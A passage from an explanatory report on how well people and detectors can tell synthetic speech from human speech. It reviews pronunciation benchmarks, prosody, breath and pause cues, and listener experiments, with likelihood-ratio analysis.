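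A model that judges the audio directly can also be wrong. Manku and colleagues found that theirs sometimes reported pronunciation errors that were not there. It ranked the systems much as eight human judges did, but a judge can rank systems correctly without identifying every misreading correctly. Async, which sells speech software and included its own model in its benchmark, also used a Gemini model to judge the audio. The Gemini model's scores agreed with those of expert linguists 97% of the time on about 300 sentence-model pairs. However, a judge that is wrong about 3% of the time is of limited use for measuring a system that misreads 4% of items.

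The best current figures come from human listeners. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test in which every system reads the same English sentences, exactly as written, in a single American voice. Each sentence contains at least one marked expression, such as 6'2", "Chapter XVII", a file path or a brand name. At least three reviewers judge nearly every clip without knowing which system produced it. They decide whether the voice pronounced each marked expression "naturally and correctly". A system's score is its yes answers divided by its total yes and no answers. The company says it takes no payment from vendors for listings or favourable results.

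The scores for four systems appear in Cao (2026), in *Fish Audio S3 Pro*, a product announcement of 2 December by the chief executive of Fish Audio, whose new model is in first place:

| System | Expressions judged correct |
|---|---|
| Fish Audio S3 Pro | 95.8% |
| ElevenLabs v4 | 91.7% |
| Fish Audio S2.1 Pro | 88.1% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 74.4% |

A vendor chose which results to publish, but Artificial Analysis ran the test. Cao gives scores by category only for Fish Audio's own two models. S3 Pro scored highest on numbers, dates and units (97.4%) and on words whose reading depends on context (97.1%). It scored lower on names and technical terms (92.9%) and on exact sequences such as codes and email addresses (91.1%). The older S2.1 Pro scored only 86.1% on context-dependent words and 79.4% on exact sequences.

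S3 Pro also scored 100% on a test by another company, Cekura, which uses speech recognisers to score the speech. The top four systems on that test all have perfect scores. The two tests use different sentences, so their results are not strictly comparable, but a perfect score from recognisers clearly doesn't rule out errors that people would hear.

Gradium's *best ai voice generators 2026* (2026) gives much lower figures for two of the same systems. Native speakers rated the systems' readings of 500 difficult sentences in five languages. Cartesia Sonic 3.6 passed 75.1% of them and Fish Audio S2.1 Pro 49.5%, whereas Fish Audio scored higher than Cartesia in Artificial Analysis's test. Gradium sells speech software, and its own model came first, with 81.0%.

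The scoring explains part of the difference. Gradium passed a sentence only if every element was right, whereas Artificial Analysis scored each marked expression separately. If errors are independent, a system that gets 88.1% of expressions right would read five in a row correctly only about 53% of the time. But scoring can't explain why the systems rank differently in the two tests. The languages and the choice of sentences must matter too, and either company could presumably have designed a test with a different winner.

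Cartesia Sonic 3.6 also led Artificial Analysis's ranking by listener preference in September, according to Gradium. The voice that people liked best still failed on about a quarter of the difficult expressions. Listeners could therefore catch synthetic speech by a reading error, such as a misread price, even when the voice sounds natural.

### Ordinary sentences

Results are very different on SEED-TTS-Eval, the usual test of ordinary reading. A system reads short sentences in a cloned voice, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and the transcript is compared with the original text to give a word error rate. Xiang and colleagues list English results for twelve systems, nine of which have a lower error rate than the human recordings (2.14%). Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS has the lowest rate, 1.24%, and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS has 1.54%.

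These figures show that the systems speak clearly and rarely skip, repeat or garble words in short sentences. They do not show that people misread more often than machines, because the recogniser may have wrongly transcribed a correct human reading due to an accent, background noise or a mumbled word. Gradium inspected the remaining errors of synthetic speech on a benchmark of this kind and found that almost all came from the recogniser, from typing or grammar mistakes in the original sentences, or from two ways of writing the same thing, rather than from the speech itself.

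Developers also train systems to achieve low word error rates. Xiang and colleagues rewarded their model partly for producing speech that a recogniser could transcribe correctly. They found that pushing the error rate down further made the speech less natural and expressive, so they stopped short of the lowest rate they could reach. A synthetic voice can have a lower word error rate than human recordings partly because its developers have optimised it for recognisers.

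A good score here is also a poor guide to how a system handles numbers and symbols. LongCat-AudioDiT, an open-source system, has a word error rate of 1.50% on SEED-TTS-Eval, well below the rate for the human recordings, but it read only 7.4% of the English items correctly in the test of numbers, codes and formulas. Manku and colleagues found a similar contrast in gpt-4o-mini-tts, which had a word error rate of 0.42% on questions and 29.90% on complex pronunciation. Some of the second figure probably comes from different ways of writing numbers and symbols rather than from misreadings.

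Speech systems can also make more errors on longer texts. Xiang and colleagues had systems read English passages of one to three minutes in a single pass. The word error rate of Dots.TTS, another open-source system, rose from 1.30% on the short sentences of SEED-TTS-Eval to 29.17% on the long passages, while VoxCPM2's rose only from 1.84% to 3.20%. A long recording can therefore contain slips that short tests don't reveal, though a user can avoid many of them by generating a few sentences at a time.

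### From test scores to evidence

These tests use sentences chosen to make systems fail, so an error rate of 4% or 25% on difficult expressions doesn't mean that a listener will catch that share of synthetic calls. Manku and colleagues had a language model make their texts harder three times, and they admit that some of the resulting texts are artificial. A real caller may mention one date and one sum of money in a minute, and no file paths.

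Reviewers at Artificial Analysis also check each marked expression against a list of acceptable readings. A person on the phone has no such list, so some of the errors counted in these scores would not help them recognize a machine voice.

Anyone preparing a recording can remove many of the remaining errors. Gradium estimates that about one difficult sentence in five needed a fix even with the best system in its test. It advises users to respell awkward names, break long numbers into groups and check the audio. They can also regenerate a bad take. Software can do some of this automatically, as GPT-4.1-mini did in the experiment by Manku and colleagues and as accent restoration did for Tagalog in *TDR*.

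Speech systems also misread Japanese, because many of its characters have several readings. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS read ordinary Japanese text with a character error rate of 3.96%. When a language model first spelled out the pronunciation in kana and a different speech system read that, the rate was 2.38%. With perfectly correct kana, it was 2.10%. The speech recogniser used for scoring had an error rate of 2.22% on a standard set of real speech, so probably few of the remaining errors were misreadings. The speech produced from kana probably sounded no less natural, since its automatic naturalness scores were about as good as those of systems that read the raw text.

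People also misread text, but Xiang and colleagues, Manku and colleagues, and Artificial Analysis report no results for people reading the same difficult expressions aloud. SEED-TTS-Eval includes human recordings, but its score mixes the speaker's errors with the recogniser's. None of these tests measures whether a misreading led anyone to identify a voice as synthetic, or whether that judgement was right. Sproat cites a study in which 69% of French sixth-graders could not correctly write a long number name in digits. The study shows that children find large numbers hard, but it tested the reverse task and is weak evidence of how well an adult reads a price aloud.

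Without a human rate there is no likelihood ratio, and the missing figure makes a great deal of difference. Suppose that a call contains three difficult expressions, that a synthetic voice misreads each as often as in Artificial Analysis's test, and that errors are independent. The table gives the likelihood ratio for hearing at least one misreading, under two invented rates for people:

| Synthetic voice | If people misread 1% | If people misread 5% |
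|---|---|---|
| Fish Audio S3 Pro | 4.1 | 0.85 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 19.8 | 4.1 |

The calculation generously assumes that the listener notices every error. Even so, the same slip can be anything from fairly strong evidence of a machine to very weak evidence of a person. An error rate of 1% may be realistic for someone reading their own address, and 5% for a call-centre worker reading unfamiliar drug names from a screen. If the worker's rate is that high, a stumble over a drug name gives the customer no reason to suspect S3 Pro. With Sonic 3.6, the stumble would favour a machine by about four to one, but the customer usually can't tell which system might be on the line.

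## Do intonation and timing give synthetic speech away?

A voice can pronounce every word of a sentence correctly but stress the wrong word or pause in the wrong place. These are errors of *prosody*, the pitch, stress, rhythm and pauses of speech. Current speech systems often produce prosody that doesn't fit the context, and a listener may well notice over several minutes. A short call gives the listener much less to notice, and some people read as monotonously as a machine.

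### Why one sentence has several melodies

A speaker saying "She published the essay in the winter issue" stresses "winter" if someone has just said that the essay ran in the spring, and "published" if someone thought that she had only sent a draft. The written sentence is the same in both cases and doesn't mark the stress.

*Knowing What to Stress* (Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 113 sentences like this one, each with two contexts that call for stress on different words. A speech system passes a sentence only if it stresses the right word and leaves the other unstressed in both contexts, so a system that always reads the sentence the same way fails. Software judged which words sounded stressed.

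| | Sentences right in both contexts |
|---|---|
| Best speech systems, given the context | 3.5% |
| Best speech system, told which word to stress | 11.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, naming the word in writing | 76.1% |

The language model could usually work out which word to stress, so the text contains enough information, but the speech systems made almost no use of it. However, the gap between 3.5% and 76.1% is partly an effect of the measurement, because only the speech was scored with stress-detecting software. The software's results matched human listeners' judgments only moderately well, and the listeners agreed little better with one another. Turetzky and colleagues also have no recordings of people reading the same sentences, and people might score well below 100% too. The comparison between the first two rows is fairer, and it shows that the systems have trouble producing the right stress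 even when they have its correct position.

Prosody also depends on how a sentence divides into phrases. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of automatic judges of synthetic speech, distinguishes stress, which depends on what is new or contrasted, from phrase breaks, which depend on grammar. The misread headline from *The Economist*, in which a Supreme Court "ruling reins in Donald Trump", needs a slight break after "ruling" to show that "ruling" is a noun and "reins" a verb.

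A speech model learns intonation and timing from recordings, and each recording contains only one of the many good ways to read its text. If the model is trained to minimise its average error, its speech tends towards an average of those readings, which is flatter than any of them. Newer models avoid this by picking one likely reading at random. That makes the speech livelier, but the reading may not suit the conversation. A system that receives one sentence at a time can't choose any better, because it has no access to what came before.

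Some models learn part of how people use intonation and timing. *ProsodyLM* (2025) describes a test in which a speaker must correct a listener who misheard a sentence such as "Isabella pushed the chair forcefully". The model slowed down for the correction, as people do.

### Two readings of *The Economist*

*The Economist* first publishes a piece online with an AI narrator and adds a human reading later if the piece goes into print. The two versions differ slightly in wording but are close enough to compare. A Language Log blogger compared them for a handful of articles in February 2026, after a friend complained about the AI narrator.

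Besides the misread headline, the blogger found a passage contrasting dollars with euros in which the human reader stressed the contrast and the AI narrator didn't. Without that stress, a listener has to work out the contrast from the words alone. A commenter on the post added that the AI narrator seemed to break its phrases wherever the text had punctuation, while the human reader broke them where the meaning required it. Another commenter had noticed that the synthetic voices in Duolingo's Greek course read questions like statements, and explained that the right intonation for a Greek question often depends on the conversation around it.

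The friend complained that nearly every sentence, and even every clause, started high and then fell, which was "fine in one sentence, but repeated 50 times in a row is awful". The blogger agreed that a single sentence sounded fine, and plotted how pitch and loudness changed from syllable to syllable in each reading to measure the difference. The blogger argues that a speech system could easily vary its melodies more, but that it would be harder to make the variations fit the style and the argument. A developer may therefore prefer one safe pattern to several wrong ones.

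The falling pattern becomes noticeable when it repeats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person uses it in 60% of sentences and a machine uses it in 95%. One falling sentence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6, which is very weak evidence of a machine. If each sentence is independent of the last, ten in a row have a ratio of (0.95 ÷ 0.6)¹⁰, or about 99.

But sentences from the same reader are not independent. Suppose one human reader in ten is as monotonous as the machine. The ratio for ten falling sentences then drops from 99 to about 9, and it can't exceed 10, however long the recording. After fifty falling sentences, the listener can be sure that the reader is monotonous, but can't tell from monotony alone whether the reader is a person or a machine.

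How strongly the pattern suggests a machine therefore depends on who else might be reading. A magazine that hires professional narrators probably employs few monotonous ones, so fifty identical falls are good evidence there. They are weaker evidence in an audiobook read by volunteers. One commenter remembered a recording of Dante's *Inferno* in which some of the readers, all apparently human, were painful to listen to. In a phone call, the pattern may not emerge, because a caller who speaks a sentence or two at a time gives the listener little to compare.

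### Measuring the voice

In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of synthetic speech on six measurements of prosody. Four of these are the average and variation of pitch, and the average and variation of the balance between regular vibration and noise in the voice. The other two are *jitter* and *shimmer*, which speech therapists use to assess hoarse or breathy voices.

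Jitter is the average difference in length between one vibration of the vocal cords and the next, as a percentage of the average length. If three vibrations last 8.0, 8.1 and 7.9 milliseconds, the differences are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15, so the jitter is 0.15 ÷ 8.0, or about 1.9%. Shimmer is the same calculation for the strength of each vibration.

Warren and colleagues used recordings from ASVspoof 2021, one of a series of public collections of real and fake speech. The detector classified 93% of the test recordings correctly, but about 96% of those recordings were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have scored higher. The equal error rate, a more informative measure, was 4.0% on the training recordings, 10.5% on other recordings of the same speakers, and 24.7% on the final test, which includes fakes from more than 100 methods. Four standard detectors that don't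 rely on prosody had rates between 22.4% and 25.6% on the same test.

Jitter, shimmer and average pitch influenced the detector most. In the moments that most affected its decisions, the real voices had less jitter and shimmer than the fakes, the opposite of what one would expect if synthetic voices were too smooth.

None of the six measurements records whether the stress fell on the right word, so the detector could not pick up a missing contrast between dollars and euros. Clips of two to five seconds, which Warren and colleagues describe as typical of such collections, are also too short to contain a repeated melody. The study is about prosody in the technical sense, but it detects something closer to a signal trace than to the faults that annoyed the *Economist* listener.

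One practical advantage of the approach is that it can withstand noise designed to fool a different detector. When Warren and colleagues added faint noise to recordings to fool one of the standard detectors, that detector's accuracy fell to 0.7%, while the prosody detector's hardly changed. Noise designed to fool the prosody detector might be more effective against it.

### Breaths and pauses

People have to breathe about 8 to 14 times a minute when they speak, but machines do not. In *Every Breath You Don't Take*, Layton, De Andrade and colleagues (2024) trained software to find breaths in podcasts and then ran it on audio versions of news articles. A simple classifier correctly identified the speech as human or synthetic in all 232 test articles, using only the number of breaths per minute, their average length and the average gap between them.

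The result is less general than a perfect score suggests. The articles came from four news outlets, two with human readers and two with synthetic voices, and no outlet supplied both training and test articles. The test must therefore have compared one outlet's synthetic voice with another outlet's human readers, so it shows only that one publisher's system didn't reproduce breathing properly.

Layton and colleagues expected their method to do worse once synthetic voices breathed often, and developers were already working on that. *Frame-Wise Breath Detection with Self-Training* (2024) used a breath finder to mark the breaths in a speech model's training text, which made the model's own breaths sound more natural. In *BreathNet*, Ye, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of breath finder to train a synthetic-speech detector to focus on breaths. Their detector had an equal error rate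 of 4.70% on In-the-Wild, a collection it was not trained on. It also analyses sound frequencies and uses several other training techniques, and Ye and colleagues report that every part contributes, so breath accounts for only part of the result.

Voice conversion avoids the problem because a person supplies the breaths. Layton and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that converted speech seemed to keep the speaker's breathing pattern, while text-to-speech software failed to produce a proper one. Stress and phrasing probably carry over too when the software preserves the speaker's timing and melody. A fraudster speaking through a converter understands the sentence and so can stress the right word.

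Pauses are easier to measure than breaths. In one dataset used in *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), pauses took up about 27% of the real recordings and 14% of the synthetic ones. Kulangareth, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Deepfake Voice Detection Using Speech Pause Patterns*, found a much smaller difference, about 13% for real recordings and 11% for cloned ones. They recorded 49 people in Toronto in 2023, cloned their voices with up to three commercial services, and had the clones read the same paragraphs as the people. The two studies define a pause differently and use different voices, so the figures don't show that the gap narrowed over time.

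| | Real voices | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| Average stretch of speech between pauses | 2.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Short pauses (under half a second) per minute | 11.7 | 9.5 |
| Longer pauses per minute | 7.0 | 5.8 |

These are differences between averages, and individual recordings overlap heavily. The lengths of the stretches of speech in real recordings had a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, three times the difference between the two averages, so a listener who counted pauses would often be wrong. A classifier that combined five pause measurements correctly classified 79% of recordings that were new to it in at least one respect, such as the speaker, the paragraph or the cloning service. Anyone with audio software can also easily remove the difference by inserting a few pauses.

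Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026), in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, combined 36 measurements of breath, voice and timing. They used recordings of at least 14 seconds so that there was some breathing to measure. The best equal error rate was 21.4% on recordings from the same collections as the training data, and 32.8% on two collections left out of training.

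In one of Staněk and colleagues' classifiers, frequent breaths counted towards a real voice and long breaths towards a fake. Many of the fakes therefore probably contained breaths, or at least sounds that the software classified as breaths, so listeners can no longer rely on missing breaths to identify a fake. Two closely related measures of shimmer pointed in opposite directions, so any one measurement is weak evidence. Some of the collections of recordings contained only fakes, and the researchers caution that the classifiers may have learned to recognise the collections instead of the voices.

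The table compares these results using the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict, which is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, voice measurements | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Kulangareth and colleagues, pauses | 87% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Staněk and colleagues, familiar collections | 79% | 21% | 3.7 |
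| Staněk and colleagues, unfamiliar collections | 67% | 33% | 2.1 |

All four ratios count as weak support on the University of Dundee's scale. The figures in three of the rows also depend on the user finding the ideal threshold, which would be difficult outside a laboratory.

### Individual speech sounds

Other researchers look for faults in single speech sounds, or phonemes. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) traced which sounds pushed a detector with an equal error rate of 8.52% towards a verdict of "fake". These sounds differed between the systems that made the speech, with no single flaw common to all of them, and the vowel in "go" varied most in importance. For emotional voice conversion, Nallaguntla, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings*, found the largest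 departures from real speech in complex vowels and in hissing sounds such as "sh", though they studied only two speakers and two systems.

A related approach considers the vocal tract, meaning the throat and mouth. Its shape determines the voice's main resonances, called formants, and a synthetic voice may combine these in ways that a real mouth would not. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector based on this idea that analyses the first two formants together with the pitch. Such a method can show an expert where a recording looks wrong, but few listeners could hear the fault and name it.

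### Emotional speech and other languages

Emotion changes pitch, loudness and timing, so it should be a hard test for both speech systems and detectors. Mahapatra, Ulgen and Sisman (2025), in *HuLA*, reasoned that a detector should first learn how real people vary their voices. They trained an existing large speech model on 100 hours of real speech to predict the pitch at each moment and whether the vocal cords were vibrating. They then trained it to detect fake speech while continuing to train it on the first task.

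Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *ProSDD*. Their training hides short stretches of speech, and for each hidden moment the model must pick the correct combination of speaker and prosody from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones. Some wrong answers have the right speaker with prosody from another moment, and others have the right prosody with another speaker.

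The table gives equal error rates for detectors whose training fakes all came from ASVspoof 2019. XLSR-SLS uses the same underlying speech model without any prosody training. EmoFake contains recordings in which software has changed the speaker's emotion, EmoSpoof-TTS contains emotional text-to-speech, and ASVspoof 5 includes speech from many modern, expressive systems.

| Detector | EmoFake | EmoSpoof-TTS | ASVspoof 5 |
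|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-SLS | 8.84% | 18.92% | 25.43% |
| HuLA | 3.01% | – | 17.34% |
| ProSDD | 3.70% | 9.54% | 16.14% |
| ProSDD without its prosody training | 14.02% | 10.02% | 28.12% |

Prosody training clearly helped on EmoFake and ASVspoof 5, but ProSDD did almost as well without it on EmoSpoof-TTS. Most of ProSDD's advantage over XLSR-SLS on emotional text-to-speech must therefore come from other differences between the two designs. HuLA also did only slightly better than XLSR-SLS on a small set of recordings with blended emotions, such as happiness mixed with surprise, with an error rate of 16.25% against 16.87%.

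The results depend heavily on the training data too. When ProSDD was trained on ASVspoof 5, whose training fakes were all text-to-speech, its error rate on EmoFake rose from 3.70% to 25.06%. EmoFake consists entirely of converted speech, which may preserve much of the original speaker's delivery. Under the same conditions, the other detectors had error rates of about 50% or more.

HuLA and ProSDD discard the prosody task after training and produce only a score, so they can't help anyone learn what to listen for.

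Detection is harder still in other languages. Cuccovillo and colleagues point out that prosodic methods depend on the language, because an intonation that is normal in one may be odd in another. In Mandarin, for example, pitch distinguishes words, while in English it mainly marks emphasis and attitude. HuLA, which learned prosody from English, had an equal error rate of 32.50% on a Mandarin collection, compared with 36.93% for XLSR-SLS, so prosody training still helped a little. The Mandarin recordings also contained added noise, which must account for some of the errors.

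HuLA's first training stage, on real English speech, seems to have hurt its performance on Latin American Spanish. The full version had an error rate of 13.51%, while a version that skipped this stage reached 8.83%. XLSR-SLS also did better than the full version, at 11.58%, although the paper describes HuLA as the best detector on Spanish. The English training probably made the model less suited to Spanish, as Mahapatra and colleagues also suggest.

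### Natural clones and flat human voices

*Finding the Human Voice in AI*, a 2025 Interspeech paper by Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, tested whether listeners find cloned voices less natural than human ones, as they should if intonation reliably gives machines away. The researchers used short extracts from children's stories and cloned three speakers with ElevenLabs and two open-source systems. They also flattened the real recordings, keeping only 30% of the pitch variation and leaving the timing and loudness unchanged. Twenty-eight British listeners then rated how natural each version sounded.

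The ratings for ElevenLabs did not differ significantly from those for the real voices. The flattened human recordings scored significantly lower than both, at about the level of XTTS-v2, one of the open-source clones. A second group of 27 listeners, who judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker, also rated ElevenLabs much like the real voices and rated the flattened recordings lower.

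With so few listeners, a small difference between ElevenLabs and the real voices could have gone undetected. The listeners also rated only naturalness and were not asked which voices were synthetic. Bakkouche and colleagues acknowledge that short extracts may hide patterns that develop over a longer passage, such as the repeated fall in *The Economist*'s narration. Even so, the experiment shows that a person with a narrow pitch range can sound less natural than a good clone, so a listener who treats a flat voice as a sign of synthesis will sometimes mistake a person for a machine and fail to detect the clone.

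Accent had a similar effect. The British listeners rated the American speaker as less natural than the two British speakers, even in the untouched recordings. A listener who relies on a general sense that something sounds odd may therefore be reacting to an unfamiliar accent.

Detectors may make the same mistake. Warren and colleagues warn that their detector could classify real speech as fake if the speaker naturally talks in a monotone or has a speech disorder, but they don't report how often this happens. Kulangareth and colleagues excluded anyone with a stutter, a vocal cord condition or even a cold, so their 25% false alarm rate applies to healthy volunteers reading clearly in a quiet room. A bank that screened callers this way could wrongly flag at least a quarter of its genuine customers, and probably more of those who stutter or pause in unusual places.

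## How well can listeners spot synthetic speech?

Listeners often mistake a flat human voice for a machine. In most recent experiments, people called about a third of real recordings fake. They caught between 30% and 73% of the fakes, depending on the system that made the voices, how the researchers chose the clips, and what else the listeners heard.

### The largest listening test

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed 35,532 judgments made by 1,768 people in an online game. Players hear a clip in English, replay it as often as they like, and decide whether it is real or fake. The game then shows the right answer and how a detector classified the clip. The fakes came from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Müller and other colleagues had run the same game in 2021, with 472 players and 13 systems.

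| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that players identified correctly | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips that players identified correctly | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detector's accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Players caught fakes almost as often as before, but they were much more likely to reject real speech. The steady average for fakes also hides large differences between types of system:

| Source of the fakes | Examples | Caught by players |
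|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | ElevenLabs, Resemble AI | 61.3% |
| Models that predict speech piece by piece, as chatbots predict text | VALL-E, Bark | 65.9% |
| Older sequence-to-sequence systems | Tacotron 2 | 75.4% |
| Flow-matching systems, which turn random noise into speech | F5-TTS, CosyVoice | 76.8% |
| A research collection of fakes | ASVspoof 5 | 85.9% |

Speech from commercial services is easy to produce and hard to detect, so the players' average of 71.2% probably overstates how well people would spot it in a fraudulent phone call. The detector did worst on systems that predict speech piece by piece (83.7%), but it still beat the players on them. It had trained partly on public recordings, which may have resembled those in the game.

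The players chose to take part and were mostly young, so they don't represent the public. The game also used the more convincing systems more often, which lowered the average hit rate. A system that players caught 90% of the time came up only about a quarter as often as one they caught 60% of the time. Müller works for both a German research institute and Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

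### What a verdict of "fake" is worth

The players labeled 71.2% of fake clips and 35.9% of real clips as fake, so a verdict of "fake" has a likelihood ratio of just under 2. That verdict is right about two-thirds of the time if half of all clips are fake, and much less often if fakes are rare.

If 100 of 10,000 clips were fake, listeners with these rates would call 71 of the fakes "fake", but also 3,554 of the 9,900 real clips. Only 71 of the 3,625 clips they called fake would actually be fake, so a "fake" verdict would raise the probability that a clip is fake from 1% to about 2%.

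People who answer the phone at home don't suspect a third of their callers, so their false alarm rate must be far lower than the players'. But a less suspicious listener also misses more fakes. Under the standard statistical model of such judgments, a listener as able as the players who mistook only 5% of real clips for fakes would catch about 23% of the fakes. If one clip in 100 were fake, only about 4.5% of the clips this listener called fake would be fake.

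### Are people losing trust in real speech?

Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more sceptical of recorded speech since 2021. Listeners' accuracy on real clips has fallen substantially, but an experiment in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation.

Lavan and colleagues played 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 British listeners. One group heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which ElevenLabs had generated to fit a given age, gender and accent, and judged 81% of the human recordings to be human. The other group heard the same human recordings mixed with clones of the speakers, and judged only 62% of them to be human. Both groups took the test on the same day, so a change in public attitudes can't explain the difference. The second group seems to have doubted real voices because the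 clones were so good.

The fakes in Müller and Choong's game also improved between 2021 and 2026, and that alone might explain the fall of 8.6 percentage points. The two versions of the game used different collections of recordings, and some of the newer real clips may have sounded odder. The players' overall accuracy of 68.7% seems to imply that about two-thirds of the judgments were of fakes, although the game was designed to play equal numbers of real and fake clips. Players who learned from the feedback that most clips were fake had good reason to answer "fake" more often.

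Listeners do mistake real speech for synthetic speech, and people who know that good clones exist may well doubt a genuine call from a relative or a genuine recording in court. But the evidence that this distrust has grown among the public since 2021 comes from one comparison, which can't separate a change in people from a change in the clips.

### Clones and carefully chosen clips

Lavan and colleagues' listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from real ones. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third group of 50 listeners, who heard human voices, clones and generic AI voices together, judged 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic AI voices to be human. Listeners in the first group rated the generic AI voices as less human than the real ones but slightly more trustworthy.

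The researchers regenerated any synthetic clips that had audible faults, and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human and synthetic speech. They also excluded human recordings with obvious reading mistakes. This made the test fair in one sense, but it removed many of the features that might help a listener recognise either a machine or a person. Each voice also spoke only one sentence.

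*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) used less polished material. The researchers used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from recordings the speakers had made themselves, and played the real and cloned voices to 300 listeners. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said "same person" about 80% of the time when a real voice was paired with its clone, but rarely when the recordings were of two different people with similar voices.

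*Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners on 80 clips, half of them synthetic. The clips came from audiobooks and celebrity interviews in both languages. Average accuracy was 59.11%, and listeners did better on real clips than on fakes.

San Segundo and colleagues made at least three versions of each clone with ElevenLabs, sometimes adjusting the text to make the speech sound more natural. At least three researchers or native speakers then agreed on which version to use. A careful forger could do the same. If a system makes a noticeable slip in 20% of its recordings, and the slips are independent, all three versions will contain one only 0.8% of the time. The test therefore measures how well people detect a prepared recording, and provides little evidence of how well they would detect an automated agent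 that speaks its first attempt.

### Why the results differ

The table gives approximate rates for the main experiments, including two discussed later in this section. San Segundo and colleagues' figures are averages across both listener groups and both languages.

| Experiment | Synthetic voices | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic ElevenLabs voices | 59% | 19% | 3.1 |
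| Mai and colleagues | One older system, one voice per language | 73% | 32% | 2.3 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, sound only | Clones of newsreaders | 63% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | 71% | 36% | 2.0 |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 61% | 33% | 1.9 |
| San Segundo and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones, best of three or more | 52% | 34% | 1.5 |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones, cleaned up | 42% | 38% | 1.1 |

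The order makes sense, since the three experiments with ElevenLabs clones are at the bottom and their ratios fall as the researchers take more care over the clips. But the experiments also differ in speakers, listeners and languages, so preparation may not account for all of the difference. Only the generic voices produced a ratio above 3, which is still weak support on the University of Dundee's scale.

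Language affects detection most when listeners don't know the language being spoken. Japanese listeners, almost none of whom knew any Spanish, caught 37% of the fakes from Spanish audiobooks and 39% of those from Spanish interviews. They caught 65% and 49% of the Japanese fakes, respectively. Müller and Choong found no significant advantage for native speakers of English, but people who choose to play a game in English presumably understand it fairly well.

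San Segundo and colleagues expected fake interviews to be easier to spot than fake audiobooks, because spontaneous hesitations are hard to imitate. Spanish listeners caught 71% of the fake Spanish interviews and 51% of the fake Spanish audiobooks, but Japanese listeners showed the opposite pattern in their own language. Barrington and colleagues found that longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge, and they suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. Part of this advantage may come from listeners recognising real speech as real, rather than detecting fakes. Six of the recordings, all of them real, were judged correctly by all 30 or so listeners who heard them.

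Listeners' scores also depend on the task. In an experiment by Mai, Bray and colleagues (*Warning*, 2023), listeners who heard single clips were right 70.4% of the time. Others heard a real and a synthetic recording of the same sentence and picked out the fake in 85.6% of cases. The standard model predicts that having two clips to choose from would raise the score to about 78%, even if listeners were no better at hearing the difference. The rest of the gain probably came from being able to compare the same words. Someone who answers a suspicious call has no genuine recording of the same sentence to compare.

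### Marking the suspicious parts

*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) reports that listeners detected fully synthetic speech at "below-chance levels". The figure depends on an unusual scoring method, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people did worse than a coin toss.

In Erscoi and Kinnunen's study, 47 listeners heard 20 clips, of which five were real, five were fully synthetic, and ten mixed real and synthetic speech. The listeners marked any parts that sounded artificial, rather than judging each clip as a whole. The researchers then divided the recordings into 0.2-second windows and counted how many the listeners had classified correctly. In the fully synthetic clips, listeners correctly marked 8.3% of the windows as artificial.

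A listener who hears one strange word in a ten-second synthetic clip might mark the half-second it lasts. The scoring adds 0.2 seconds on either side to allow for slow reactions, so the mark covers 0.9 seconds of the clip. The listener scores 9%, despite correctly noticing something artificial. A score of 50% would be chance only if listeners guessed at random for each window, which they don't.

The real clips are a better comparison. Listeners marked 3.6% of the windows in those clips, so they were about 2.3 times as likely to mark a window of fully synthetic speech as one of real speech. This ratio is close to those in the table above. When Erscoi and Kinnunen pooled the marks, all five fully synthetic clips were classed as partly synthetic. As a group, the listeners had found something wrong with every clip but underestimated how much was fake. They also rated the synthetic voices lower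 in quality than the real ones.

In the mixed clips, listeners marked 29.3% of the synthetic windows and 11.4% of the real ones. Real speech in the same clip seems to make a synthetic word stand out, but it also leads people to mark some real words.

### Labels and distractions

Erscoi and Kinnunen also tested whether context affects listeners' judgments. On a random half of the trials, a label said the clip came from "a verified source", whether or not it was real. Some listeners received instructions describing a promising new technology, while others read a warning about attackers. Before each clip, listeners also saw either a pleasant or an unpleasant picture.

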